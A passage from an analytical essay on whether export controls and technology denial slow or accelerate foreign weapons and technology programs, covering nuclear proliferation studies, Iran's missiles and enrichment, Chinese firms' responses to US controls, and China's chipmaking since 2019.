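e^(1.478 ± 1.96 × 0.694) ≈ 1.1 to 17

Help could have made very little difference or an enormous one. But the finding held when Kroenig left out each of the three states in turn, and the estimated effect rose to more than 1,200 percent when he compared recipients only with similar states that had received no help.

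A harder problem is that suppliers and recipients choose each other. A government that badly wants the bomb will search more actively for help, and statistical controls for its wealth, rivalries and alliances cannot fully account for how much it wants one. The coding is also questionable, because the article presents Egypt as a state that repeatedly failed to find a supplier but lists it as a recipient of French help from 1980.

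A state's own industry appears to matter more than outside help. In the larger sample, states that made their own steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity were about 31 times as likely as others to get the bomb in a given year. This is closer to Kemp's view than the article's title suggests, because it means a state's own abilities matter a great deal. Eight of the twelve recipients had not built a bomb by the end of 2025.

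Kroenig finds that help speeds programs up and Montgomery finds that it slows them down, but they mostly describe different kinds of help. France built Israel a large reactor and a plutonium plant, trained its scientists and let them watch French nuclear tests. Israel went from a small research reactor in 1958 to a bomb in 1967. Khan's customers got documents and parts from a dealer, and some of the parts were used or broken. The American task force that ranked ways of passing on technology in 1976 put turnkey factories and teaching at the top, which fits this difference. Denial probably achieves most when it keeps experienced governments from building whole plants for other states and teaching people to run them.

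Lisa Langdon Koch's article "Frustration and Delay" argues that controls are useful even when they don't stop a program, because they frustrate and delay it. Koch's later book, *Nuclear Decisions* (2023), treats a weapons program as a long series of decisions to speed up or turn back. According to the Arms Control Association's *July/August 2024 Books of Note* (2024), the book explains these decisions by the nuclear agency's autonomy, the military's role, and the permissiveness of international conditions. Koch compares nine states across three periods, from one with few controls (the Soviet Union, France and Israel) to one with many (Pakistan, South Africa and Brazil).

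If programs work this way, a delay can matter beyond the years it adds, because it gives leaders more chances to change their minds. But case studies like these are better at showing how controls delay a program than how long the delay lasts, so they provide no figure to compare with Kroenig's percentages.

### When suppliers compete

Denial fails if even one capable supplier refuses to take part. Gheorghe describes nuclear trade as a market with buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", her name for the great powers that try to limit sales. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another to get better equipment, lower prices and looser conditions.

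The great powers can prevent this by organizing the suppliers into a cartel with common rules, but they must cooperate to do so. Gheorghe therefore expects denial to work best when there is one dominant power, less well when there are two, and worst when there are several. Intense rivalry among the powers makes denial harder still.

She tested this by identifying who supplied each of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. The pattern matched her prediction. Seven states got the bomb from 1945 to 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals and there was no effective cartel. Two got it from 1975 to 1990, after the superpowers had created the Nuclear Suppliers Group together, and one from 1991 to 2014, when the United States was dominant. The rate fell from roughly one state every four years to one every eight, and then to one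 in 24 years.

Ten cases in three periods cannot settle whether denying technology speeds up a state's program. The early period includes the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which had the science and industry to build a bomb almost regardless of what they could buy abroad. The cartel was also not the only change between periods, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and American sanctions became more serious later that decade.

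Stewart, drawing on archival work, considers the Nuclear Suppliers Group incomplete until the 1990s, whereas Gheorghe calls it highly effective from the start. France refused to make inspection of all a buyer's nuclear plants a condition of sale, and did not want a nuclear version of CoCom. The other members stopped holding meetings instead of working on other problems. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods, but controls on particular items took several years to arrange. The group met again after inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's program in 1991, and then adopted rules for dual-use goods.

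Both accounts can be largely right, because Gheorghe counts sales of entire plants and leaves out trade in components. The guidelines published in 1978 asked for restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium plants, and those sales fell sharply. Buyers like Pakistan and Iraq looked instead for parts, which were hardly controlled, so for about a decade denial mostly changed what excluded states bought.

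Pakistan also shows how rivalry between states weakens denial. China helped it because both feared India. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's cooperation and eased its own sanctions.

### Condor and Iran's missiles

Argentina started its Condor rocket as a space project in the 1970s, and the West German company MBB did much of the contract work. In the mid-1980s, Argentina joined Egypt and Iraq to develop a larger version, Condor II, as a ballistic missile with an intended range of about 1,000 kilometers. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 was meant to stop such projects. Egypt withdrew at the end of the decade. Iraq invested heavily in its own version, the Badr-2000, but never got the factories it needed. UN inspectors estimated that the missile would have flown only 620 to 750 kilometers. Argentina canceled Condor II in the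 early 1990s and joined the missile regime in 1993.

Controls helped end the project, since all three partners relied on European firms. But Argentina had other reasons to stop. It was deep in debt, and the military government that started the project had been replaced by a civilian one that wanted good relations with Washington.

During the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988, Iraq fired missiles at Iranian cities, and an American embargo cut off spare parts for Iran's mostly American-built air force. Iran could not easily replace its aircraft, but it could get missiles from Libya and North Korea. Braun and Chyba list Iran, Libya and Pakistan among the countries whose missile programs North Korea helped. North Korea could supply them partly because denial had failed to stop its own program. Salisbury describes "huge steps forward" there despite an embargo on missile technology.

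Iran later made missiles in large numbers at home, and in October 2024 it fired about 180 at Israel in one night. Its air force still flies aircraft from before the 1979 revolution. Denial kept Iran from having a modern air force and probably pushed it towards missiles and drones as substitutes. Of the cases here, this is the closest to an example of denial speeding up a weapons program. But Iran had been fighting Iraq and might have wanted missiles anyway to answer Iraq's.

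Iran's attack drones fall below the missile regime's 500-kilogram payload threshold. The Shahed-136, which Russia used against Ukraine from 2022, carries about a tenth of that weight and, by a common estimate, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. Investigators who examined Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine found that most of the electronic components came from American and other Western companies. Iran still depended on foreign parts, but many were ordinary commercial goods that are very hard to withhold from one country.

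### Whether controls created the wish for a weapon

Developing states still complain that supply-side controls break the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise. SIPRI (2025) notes that they did so most recently in UN General Assembly resolutions. Missile controls cause similar resentment. *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) reports that critics see even the Hague Code of Conduct, a looser agreement with many more members, as a tool of the haves against the have-nots. But very few of the states that complain have ever had a weapons program, so resentment alone does not seem to produce one.

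Pakistan clearly wanted a bomb before it was denied technology. Its leaders chose to seek one two years before India's test and six years before France canceled the plutonium plant. Losing the French plant made enrichment more important, but Pakistan had already started on it.

Iraq is the strongest case of a government becoming more determined, though export controls were not the cause. Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi and Libyan programs, has argued that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a secret and much better funded one.

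There is also evidence that the threat of denial has kept states from pursuing weapons programs. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that selection effects hide the successes of sanctions. A state that depends on American trade, aid or troops, and believes it would lose them, never starts a program or stops early, as Taiwan did. The states that go ahead and suffer sanctions are those with the least to lose, so the visible record makes sanctions look ineffective.

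The reviewers in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), a roundtable on Miller's later book, largely accept this. One reads the book as implying that there would be far more than nine nuclear states today without American policy. Another cautions that the effects of sanctions are hard to separate from those of the supplier controls introduced in the same years. Sanctions threaten a state's whole economy and alliances, so their success is at best indirect evidence that denying it technology works.

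The ability to build a bomb also doesn't reliably lead a state to want one. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) finds that most states able to make bomb material have put off or given up the option of a weapon over the past five decades. Kroenig, however, thinks that a state that could easily build a bomb will be strongly tempted to do so. If he is right, denying a state the technology makes it want a weapon less, because it can't easily build one.

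### Iran's enrichment program

Iran has the strongest case that denial drove it to make its own nuclear fuel. Before the 1979 revolution it bought a share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, but it never received the enriched uranium it expected. Iranian officials have long cited this as a reason to enrich at home. In 2010, after talks about foreign fuel for a research reactor in Tehran broke down, Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent, far above what a power station needs. It said it had no other way to get the fuel. These refusals gave Iran a public argument for independence, and the skills it gained from enrichment would also help it build a bomb sooner.

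Iran began its secret purchases during its war with Iraq, which was using chemical weapons against it, so fear explains them at least as well as the denial of technology does. According to Carnegie, Khan offered Iran 2,000 centrifuges in 1987, and Iran bought only a few.

Iran's progress was slow. It did not announce that it had enriched uranium until April 2006, 19 years after Khan's offer. The poor Pakistani design, limited access to parts and weak management all slowed the work, and Iran suspended much of it for parts of 2003 to 2005 during talks with European governments. Iran knew its first centrifuge was bad, but Montgomery reports that it could not test one based on a new design until 2009. Sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer virus, caused further delays, and the saboteurs benefited from what intelligence agencies had learned about Khan's machines. Kroenig cites a 2007 American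 intelligence estimate that Iran might be able to produce nuclear weapons as early as 2009, a date that proved much too early.

According to that estimate, Iran also halted its weapons work in 2003 because of international pressure. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and it shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then expanded its program well past the agreed limits. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Strict controls on nuclear technology applied to Iran throughout this period, so they cannot explain why its uranium stock first shrank and then grew. The agreement and its collapse explain the change better, which supports Kemp's view that policy has to deal with motives.

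When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The United States bombed three of the sites later that month, and UN sanctions returned in September. At the end of the year, inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was. By then Iran was making its own centrifuges in several newer designs. Export controls cannot remove know-how a country already has, which may be why Israel also killed more than ten Iranian nuclear scientists in the June attacks.

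## How Chinese firms responded to US controls, 1999 to 2022

Governments ran most of the programs described so far, but US controls on China since the 1990s have mainly affected companies, which leave yearly records of their imports, research spending and patents. Researchers can use these records to compare firms that lost access to a technology with similar firms that kept it, which is impossible with a single national bomb project. These comparisons are useful because the best-known Chinese successes under the controls began before the controls did.

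### Satellites and supercomputers

In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on China's Long March rockets. After two launches failed, in 1995 and 1996, engineers from the satellites' makers, Hughes and Loral, advised the Chinese on what had gone wrong. Members of Congress feared that the advice would improve China's missiles. In March 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites to its munitions list, which soon ended their launches in China. No Western communications satellite flew on a Chinese rocket again until 2005, when the French company Alcatel supplied one without American parts.

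China then developed its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4, and exported it. It had already launched its first communications satellite in 1984, and a mid-sized model, developed with some German help, was working in orbit by 1997. The first DFH-4 failed soon after its 2006 launch. The American decision may have given Chinese satellite makers more customers at home, but there is little sign that it sped up the DFH-4, and China's launch business lost several years of foreign orders because of it.

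The supercomputer case looks much more like acceleration. In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that had been the world's fastest since 2013. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. It ran at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second, nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

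Sixteen months or so is too short a time to design a processor, make 40,960 of them and assemble the computer, so work on TaihuLight must have begun before the refusal. The Sunway line of processors dates from the mid-2000s, and an earlier Sunway computer had ranked 14th in the world in 2011. The refusal more clearly affected Tianhe-2, whose builders had to replace Intel's accelerators with a Chinese design. The upgraded machine did not enter the world rankings until June 2018, about three years late. TaihuLight was also less capable than its rank suggested, because its memory was slow. The older Tianhe-2, with its Intel chips, beat it on a second test that depends more on memory.

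TaihuLight still gave China a world-leading supercomputer with domestic processors, and the refusal probably increased official interest in such machines. The United States continued its restrictions, and in 2021 it put Sunway Microelectronics and six other Chinese supercomputing organizations on the Entity List (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, *Technological Decoupling?*, 2024).

### The 2007 rule and its comparison group

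The best evidence on how firms respond comes from a lesser-known US rule restricting exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The Commerce Department published a draft in July 2006 that covered 77 products, counted by customs category. After companies commented, officials reviewed each product's military usefulness, how much of it the United States exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 products and kept 59, including jet engines, computer-controlled machine tools, lasers and optical fiber.

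The final version, known as the "China Military Catch-All Rule", took effect in June 2007. It required an American company to get a license if it knew, or should have known, that one of these products would have a military use in China. Smaller exporters in particular had trouble working out which Chinese buyers had military ties, so many avoided risky sales.

Liu and colleagues used the 18 dropped products to form a comparison group. They compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with manufacturers that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. Their data cover about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013 and combine customs records, a government survey and patent applications.

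Looking only at the firms that lost access would mislead, because research and patenting were growing all over China. Looking only at the years after 2007 would mislead too, because the two groups may always have differed. A method called difference-in-differences deals with both problems by subtracting one group's change from the other's:

effect = (change among firms that lost access) − (change among comparison firms)

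Suppose, hypothetically, that the share of firms doing research rises from 30 to 42 percent among those that lost access, and from 28 to 36 percent among the others. The first group rose by 12 percentage points and the second by 8, so the estimated effect of the rule is 4 points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can check that assumption directly, but it is more plausible because research and patenting had followed similar paths in the two groups before 2007. Liu and colleagues also compared firms within the same county and year, so that a local boom would not distort the result.

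| Outcome | Share of firms before 2007 | Change in share, in percentage points | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| Research and development (R&D) | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| Patent applications, all subjects | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
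| Suppliers' patent applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +4.4 | +361% |

The rule hurt these firms. Their imports of controlled goods from all countries fell by more than half, so they could not make up for the lost American goods by buying from Europe or Japan. Their R&D and patenting rose within about two years and stayed higher until the data end in 2013. Patents on unrelated subjects also rose, by 41.6 percent, so the firms were doing more than copying the goods they had lost. They may have been redesigning products to need fewer of those goods. The response came from private companies, but the sample has too few state-owned firms to tell much about them.

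The last row of the table covers Chinese companies that made the controlled goods and sold them to the affected importers. Their related patent applications rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base. The average supplier had filed about 0.02 a year, or one for every 50 suppliers, and this rose by about 0.07. The suppliers' total R&D spending and their patents on other subjects did not clearly change. Still, the increase in related applications is what the infant-industry argument predicts.

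### How far to trust the 2007 results

The increase in related patents is the firmest finding, because it was statistically significant in both of two further checks by Liu and colleagues. The first check paired each affected firm with a very similar comparison firm, and the rise in R&D was no longer significant, meaning that it could easily have been chance. The second weighted the comparison firms so that their earlier path matched that of the affected firms, and the rise in total patents lost significance. Liu and colleagues attribute the second check's weaker results to its smaller sample, which is plausible.

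The percentages are also less exact than they look. Most firms filed no patents in most years, and two-thirds of the time they reported no R&D. To handle these zeros, Liu and colleagues transformed the amounts with a function resembling a logarithm. Cao and colleagues, who faced the same problem, warn that such methods can bias an estimate and make it hard to interpret. The changes in the share of firms doing any R&D or filing any patents are safer to rely on, and they are modest, at 3.6 percentage points for R&D and 2.8 for patents.

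Chinese firms often file patents to win subsidies or please officials, and a patent doesn't show that its owner can make the product well, cheaply or in quantity. The number of applications that the patent office later granted also rose, which suggests that at least some of the extra filings had merit. But while the affected firms filed more patents, their sales fell by about 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent compared with the other group.

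Another weakness of the supplier result is that the tax invoices showing who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues assumed that the same companies had been suppliers all along. Some may have won their customers after 2007 because they had developed a substitute for an American product, and companies that tried and failed to develop one would be missing from the data. This could make the average supplier look more inventive than it was.

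Chinese industrial policy may also explain part of the response. The state plan of 2006, which called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, also gave priority to advanced machine tools and large aircraft. These fields overlap more with the 59 controlled products than with the 18 others, which included textile machinery and voltage meters. If public money followed the plan, the affected firms would have done more research than the comparison firms even without the American rule. Liu and colleagues adjusted for ownership, market concentration, trade and tariffs, but not for subsidies to particular industries. However, converting American control codes into customs categories put some uncontrolled goods, such as headphones and lamps, among the 59, which would normally make the estimated effects too small.

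The study gives good reason to believe that losing access to foreign goods led some Chinese firms to research those goods more, but it doesn't show that China reached any capability sooner. Chinese firms used fewer of the controlled goods, at least imported ones, and there are no figures on the quantity or quality of those they could make at home. Most of the goods were also much easier to replace than a frontier chip, which few firms anywhere can make.

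### The Entity List

Unlike the 2007 rule, which listed products, the Entity List lists buyers. The United States added only 42 Chinese organizations to it between 1997 and 2010. It added 411 between 2018 and 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang (2025) in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*.

Hayakawa and Yang studied publicly traded Chinese manufacturers and information technology companies, and found that American officials were more likely to put the more productive and more heavily subsidized ones on the list. Such companies might have increased their research even without being listed, so they paired each listed company with one that had seemed about equally likely to be listed, based on productivity, equipment per worker, state ownership and subsidies.

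In the year a company joined the list, its R&D spending did not clearly change compared with its pair. Its total assets fell by about 6 percent, though this result disappeared with another method, and its government subsidies rose by about 23 percent. Companies whose license applications American officials still considered individually built up their inventories, probably as insurance against a complete ban. Companies whose applications officials would normally refuse received more subsidies. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), the journal version of the study, reports the same pattern.

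Several earlier studies had found more R&D, but some of them measured it as a share of total assets. Hayakawa and Yang point out that this share can rise because the company is shrinking. If a company spends 5 million yuan on R&D and its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, the share rises from 5 percent to 5.3 percent without any extra research. This explanation is incomplete, because at least one earlier study also found that R&D spending itself rose. That study did not correct for how officials choose companies, which seems a more important difference than the choice of measure.

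Hayakawa and Yang followed companies for only a year or so after they were added to the list, and companies may take longer to change their research budgets. Huawei is not in their sample because it has no publicly traded shares. It increased its R&D spending every year after it was added to the list in 2019, but that spending grew more slowly from 2018 to 2022, at about 12 percent a year, than in the three years before, when it grew 19 percent a year.

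Studies of patents contradict one another more directly. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) reports that, in a sample of 2,891 publicly traded manufacturers, companies filed about 28 percent more invention patents after they were added to the US Entity List. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also reports increases in patents and R&D. But Cao and colleagues at the World Bank found that patent applications fell by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent when frequently cited patents were given more weight. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found a short-term decline between 2010 and 2017, which they attribute partly to poorer imported inputs.

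*Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about American tariffs, but its results help to explain the disagreement. In the simplest comparison, patenting grew roughly 30 percent more at companies on the list than at other companies. After adjustment for industry and for each company's size and profits, the difference shrank to about 18 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Ma, Ma and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining difference reflects the kind of company that officials put on the list.

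| Study | Years of data | Comparison companies | Result for companies on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayakawa and Yang | 2015–2022 | Matched by productivity, equipment, ownership and subsidies | No clear change in R&D |
| Cao and colleagues | 2006–2021 | Matched by sector and patent history | 9.9% fewer patent applications |
| Ma and colleagues | 2014–2021 | Other publicly traded companies with patents, adjusted for size, profits and tariffs | No clear change in patents or R&D |
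| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | 2015–2023 | Other publicly traded manufacturers, adjusted for size and finances | 28% more patent applications |

The evidence for acceleration tends to be weaker in studies with more carefully chosen comparison companies. There are only a handful of studies, and they cover different companies and years, but this pattern is what we would expect if American officials tend to restrict companies that are already growing fast.

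The studies also count patents differently. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* counts applications at China's patent office, which are relatively easy to increase. As a rough measure of quality, it uses the share of applications that the office granted within 18 months. That share fell by almost 4 percentage points for companies on the list, compared with an average share of about 9 percent for all companies. The measure is imperfect because the office gives priority to fields that the government favors. Cao and colleagues count each invention once, wherever in the world its owner first filed it. The decline they found after adjusting for quality also suggests that quality fell. Some companies probably filed more patents, but of lower average value.

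Cao and colleagues also found that the whole decline came from companies that had previously invented things with Americans, and that these companies then worked less with American inventors. Companies without such partners filed more patents after joining the list. This fits the view that know-how passes best from person to person, and it suggests that denial most harmed firms that had been learning directly from foreigners. Companies that already had many patents suffered less.

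Companies on the list often lost business even if their research held up. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) examined private and publicly traded companies from 2012 to 2024. All three work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They estimate that being added to the list reduced a company's revenue by 58 percent, its employment by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent, without a significant effect on its solvency. The fall in assets is six times the one Hayakawa and Yang found, probably in part because the MITRE study includes private companies and later years. The study may also overstate the damage, because Albertson and colleagues could not see whether companies had moved business into new affiliates that were not on the list.

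### Gains for suppliers

Studies agree more about the companies that might replace American suppliers. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, report that companies under US sanctions became less profitable and less innovative, as did companies in downstream fields, which relied on their technology. Companies in upstream fields, whose technology the sanctioned companies relied on, became more productive and did more original research. Cao and colleagues used a similar method and also found that patents rose modestly in upstream fields and fell in downstream ones.

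Both studies trace technology through patent citations rather than sales between companies. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a preliminary draft, looked at actual suppliers. When the US added a Chinese company to the Entity List, the share prices of its Chinese suppliers tended to rise and those of its American suppliers tended to fall. The Chinese suppliers later earned higher profits and increased their R&D and patenting. Together with the results for suppliers in the 2007 study, this is the most consistent evidence that denial speeds up domestic innovation, although Yu and colleagues found that upstream companies were among the worst affected before 2018.

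A gain for suppliers may not help the country as a whole, at least at first, because their customers may have to pay more or accept poorer parts. Ma and colleagues found that companies that imported more of the products under US export controls filed fewer patents and did less R&D after 2018, the opposite of the 2007 result. The evidence is weak because the average number of controlled product categories that a company imported hardly changed, from 1.43 to 1.44. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every importer will respond as importers did in 2007.

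Han and colleagues also studied whole sectors, measuring how often Chinese and American patents cite each other. Chinese firms in sectors with weaker links to the United States filed more patents, but had lower profits, productivity and market value. By the same kind of measure, China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009 and then declined. Most Entity List additions came a decade later, so they cannot explain why the decline began.

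### French spinners, Russian firms and rare earths

Napoleon's blockade also helped French cotton spinners at the expense of the weavers who bought their yarn. Juhász's study of the blockade has the advantage of measuring productive capacity directly and over several decades. The Chinese evidence is mostly patents and spending, and the Entity List studies cover only a few years.

Russia shows how subsidies can make sanctions look beneficial. Dzhamilya Nigmatulina studied Russian firms that came under Western sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. According to Albertson and colleagues' summary, the firms imported less, but their revenue and capital increased. The government had compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans, while other Russian firms found it harder to borrow. An early version of the paper was subtitled "How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost". Other researchers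 have found that sanctioned Russian firms lost revenue and staff, so it is disputed whether even the favored firms gained.

Studies that compare Chinese companies on the Entity List with other Chinese companies will also overstate the national gain if the government gives more money to the listed companies and less to the rest. This is a real possibility, since Hayakawa and Yang found a 23 percent rise in subsidies. The Russian sanctions are only a rough guide to technology denial because they also restricted finance and came during a war.

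China itself restricted supplies to other countries in 2010, when it cut its export quotas for rare earths during a dispute with Japan over islands in the East China Sea. Liu and colleagues and the MITRE paper both report a finding by Laura Alfaro and co-authors that innovation and exports then surged outside China in industries that use a lot of these metals. This supports the acceleration argument more strongly than most of the Chinese evidence does, because exports rose along with innovation.

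But the firms that responded included some of the world's most advanced manufacturers. They already knew how to make their products, and could look for ways to use less of a scarce material or find it elsewhere. A Chinese company cut off from advanced chipmaking tools has to learn to make something that only a few foreign companies have ever made. Even after the surge in innovation, manufacturers around the world still relied on China for most of their refined rare earths fifteen years later, so Beijing could threaten to withhold them again.

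## China's chip factories since the 2019 Huawei listing

China's chip factories are a more direct test of the effects of denial than patent counts, because analysts have taken apart and dated the factories' chips and the Chinese government published its targets before the American restrictions began.

### Nodes, lithography and yield

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, deposit new material, clean the surface and polish it flat. Companies call each generation of this technology a process node and name it in nanometers (nm), or millionths of a millimeter. The number once measured a physical feature of the chip, but now it only indicates the generation. A smaller number means more transistors in the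 same area.

The finest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light:

line width = k × wavelength / NA

The narrowest line a lithography machine can print is about k × wavelength / NA. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good practice. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use 193 nm light and a film of water between lens and wafer that raises NA to 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, which gives lines of about 12 nm.

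The finest wires on a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide. An immersion machine can still make them by exposing the same layer several times, a method called multiple patterning, but every extra exposure costs time and can go wrong. This lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a simple model,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. If D is 0.5, a phone chip of 1 square centimeter has a yield of 61 percent, but an AI accelerator of 6 square centimeters has a yield of only 5 percent. If D falls to 0.1, the yields are 90 and 55 percent. A factory can therefore do well with phone chips and still struggle to make AI chips.

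Only ASML makes commercial EUV machines. According to AI Futures Project and The Substrate's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. Lithography of all kinds accounts for nearly a quarter of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment, as Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports.

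### Chinese chip policy before 2019

In 2014 the Chinese government founded a national investment fund for chips, usually called the Big Fund. Its first phase was worth about $20 billion, according to *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service. In 2015, the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set a goal for domestic chips to meet 70 percent of Chinese demand by 2025. The plan's technical roadmap included EUV machines in its equipment targets.

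The Big Fund invested in the equipment maker AMEC, which produces etching machines, as early as 2015. But Chinese chipmakers had little interest in buying domestic machines while they could get better foreign ones. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS put the domestic share of the Chinese equipment market at only 10 to 15 percent before the controls tightened.

Foreign companies also taught their Chinese customers a great deal. Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, reports that equipment suppliers helped plan factories, install machines and solve production problems, and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes. SMIC, China's largest foundry, hired Liang Mong Song, a senior engineer who had worked for TSMC and Samsung, and other engineers followed him. By late 2019 SMIC was producing 14 nm chips, about four years after TSMC started production on a comparable node.

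### Huawei loses TSMC, and SMIC loses its EUV machine

The United States added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed, because the listing did not cover chips made in Taiwan with mostly non-American content. A year later the Commerce Department extended its rules to chips that any foundry made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying the company in September 2020. Huawei relied partly on a stockpile of chips, but its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021.

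SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018. According to Allen's CSIS paper, the US government persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel the export license. The US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, which blocked equipment needed only for chips of 10 nm or below.

That month Liang wrote to SMIC's board that the company had finished developing a 7 nm process and would begin trial production in April 2021. He added that work on 5 nm and 3 nm was waiting for EUV machines. Liang was threatening to resign and had reason to stress his achievements. Still, his letter suggests that SMIC had developed its 7 nm process before most of the controls on its equipment took effect, and that the loss of EUV was already holding up the next node.

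Huawei had China's best chip designers, and until 2020 it bought its most advanced chips in Taiwan. The TSMC cutoff also helped SMIC by forcing Huawei to help it make those chips. This fits the infant-industry argument and is probably the clearest way denial advanced Chinese chipmaking.

### The October 2022 rules and the 7 nm phone

The American rules of October 2022 applied to China as a whole. They restricted equipment for making advanced memory and logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, and they barred Americans from supporting such production without a license. Equipment for older nodes stayed legal. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes price spikes and job cuts in the Chinese industry soon afterwards. A later CSIS paper by Shivakumar and co-authors reports that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022. But the rules came in October,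 too late to explain most of the year's decline, and demand for electronics was already weak.

In July 2022 the consultancy TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making a 7 nm chip for mining bitcoin, so the October 2022 export controls could not have prompted the technology. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Many commentators took the phone as proof that the controls had failed or even backfired. Demand from Huawei turned 7 nm chips from a small specialty product into one that SMIC made by the million. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* reports that SMIC made them on DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect.

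Huawei's 2023 phone had a less advanced processor than its 2020 flagship. The 2020 phone used a 5 nm processor made by TSMC, as did that year's iPhone. By 2023, Huawei was using 7 nm while Apple was using 3 nm.

TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, so SMIC's manufacturing was about five years behind in 2023 if measured by the phone, or three years if measured by the mining chip. In December 2025, TechInsights examined a newer Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC had improved its process but had not matched the density of TSMC's 5 nm node, which dates from 2020. TSMC now makes 2 nm chips. The gap in late 2026 is therefore between six and eight years, up from four in 2019.

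The loss of EUV machines would produce this pattern, but other companies have also fallen behind without being denied technology. The American foundry GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7 nm chips in 2018, and Intel fell years behind TSMC even though it could buy any machine ASML made. Without controls, SMIC would probably have reached 5 nm sooner, but it might still have fallen behind.

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced nodes. In February 2024 the Financial Times, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that SMIC's yield on these nodes was less than a third of TSMC's and that its prices were 40 to 50 percent higher.

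### Where China bought its equipment instead

Bonnet and colleagues studied monthly exports of 32 chip-related products from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They asked whether exports of controlled products to China changed more than exports of the same products to other countries, and more than exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China.

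American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent, depending on the method, while American equipment exports did not clearly change. Equipment exports from the other economies rose by 66 percent, with the largest increases from the European Union (139 percent), Singapore (94 percent) and Japan (65 percent). Taiwan was the exception, with equipment exports falling by 38 percent and chip exports by 26 percent. In a stricter test that allowed for shifts in each country's demand for broad product groups, the overall rise in equipment exports from these economies was about 37 percent, which was still statistically significant.

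Chinese factories probably replaced American machines with European and Japanese ones. They were also buying early, before supply could be restricted, because Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in 2023. Bonnet and colleagues found that the increase built up after about eight months and was largest after the American rules that took effect in November 2023. They attribute this partly to the breadth of those rules, but they mistakenly count memory controls and about 140 company listings from December 2024 among them.

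The customs categories also record where a machine was shipped from, not who made it. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.6 times American equipment exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, as the companies supplied more of the market from plants in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Some of the third-country gain that the European researchers found was therefore probably sales by American companies from plants abroad.

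### Stockpiles and machines that are still legal

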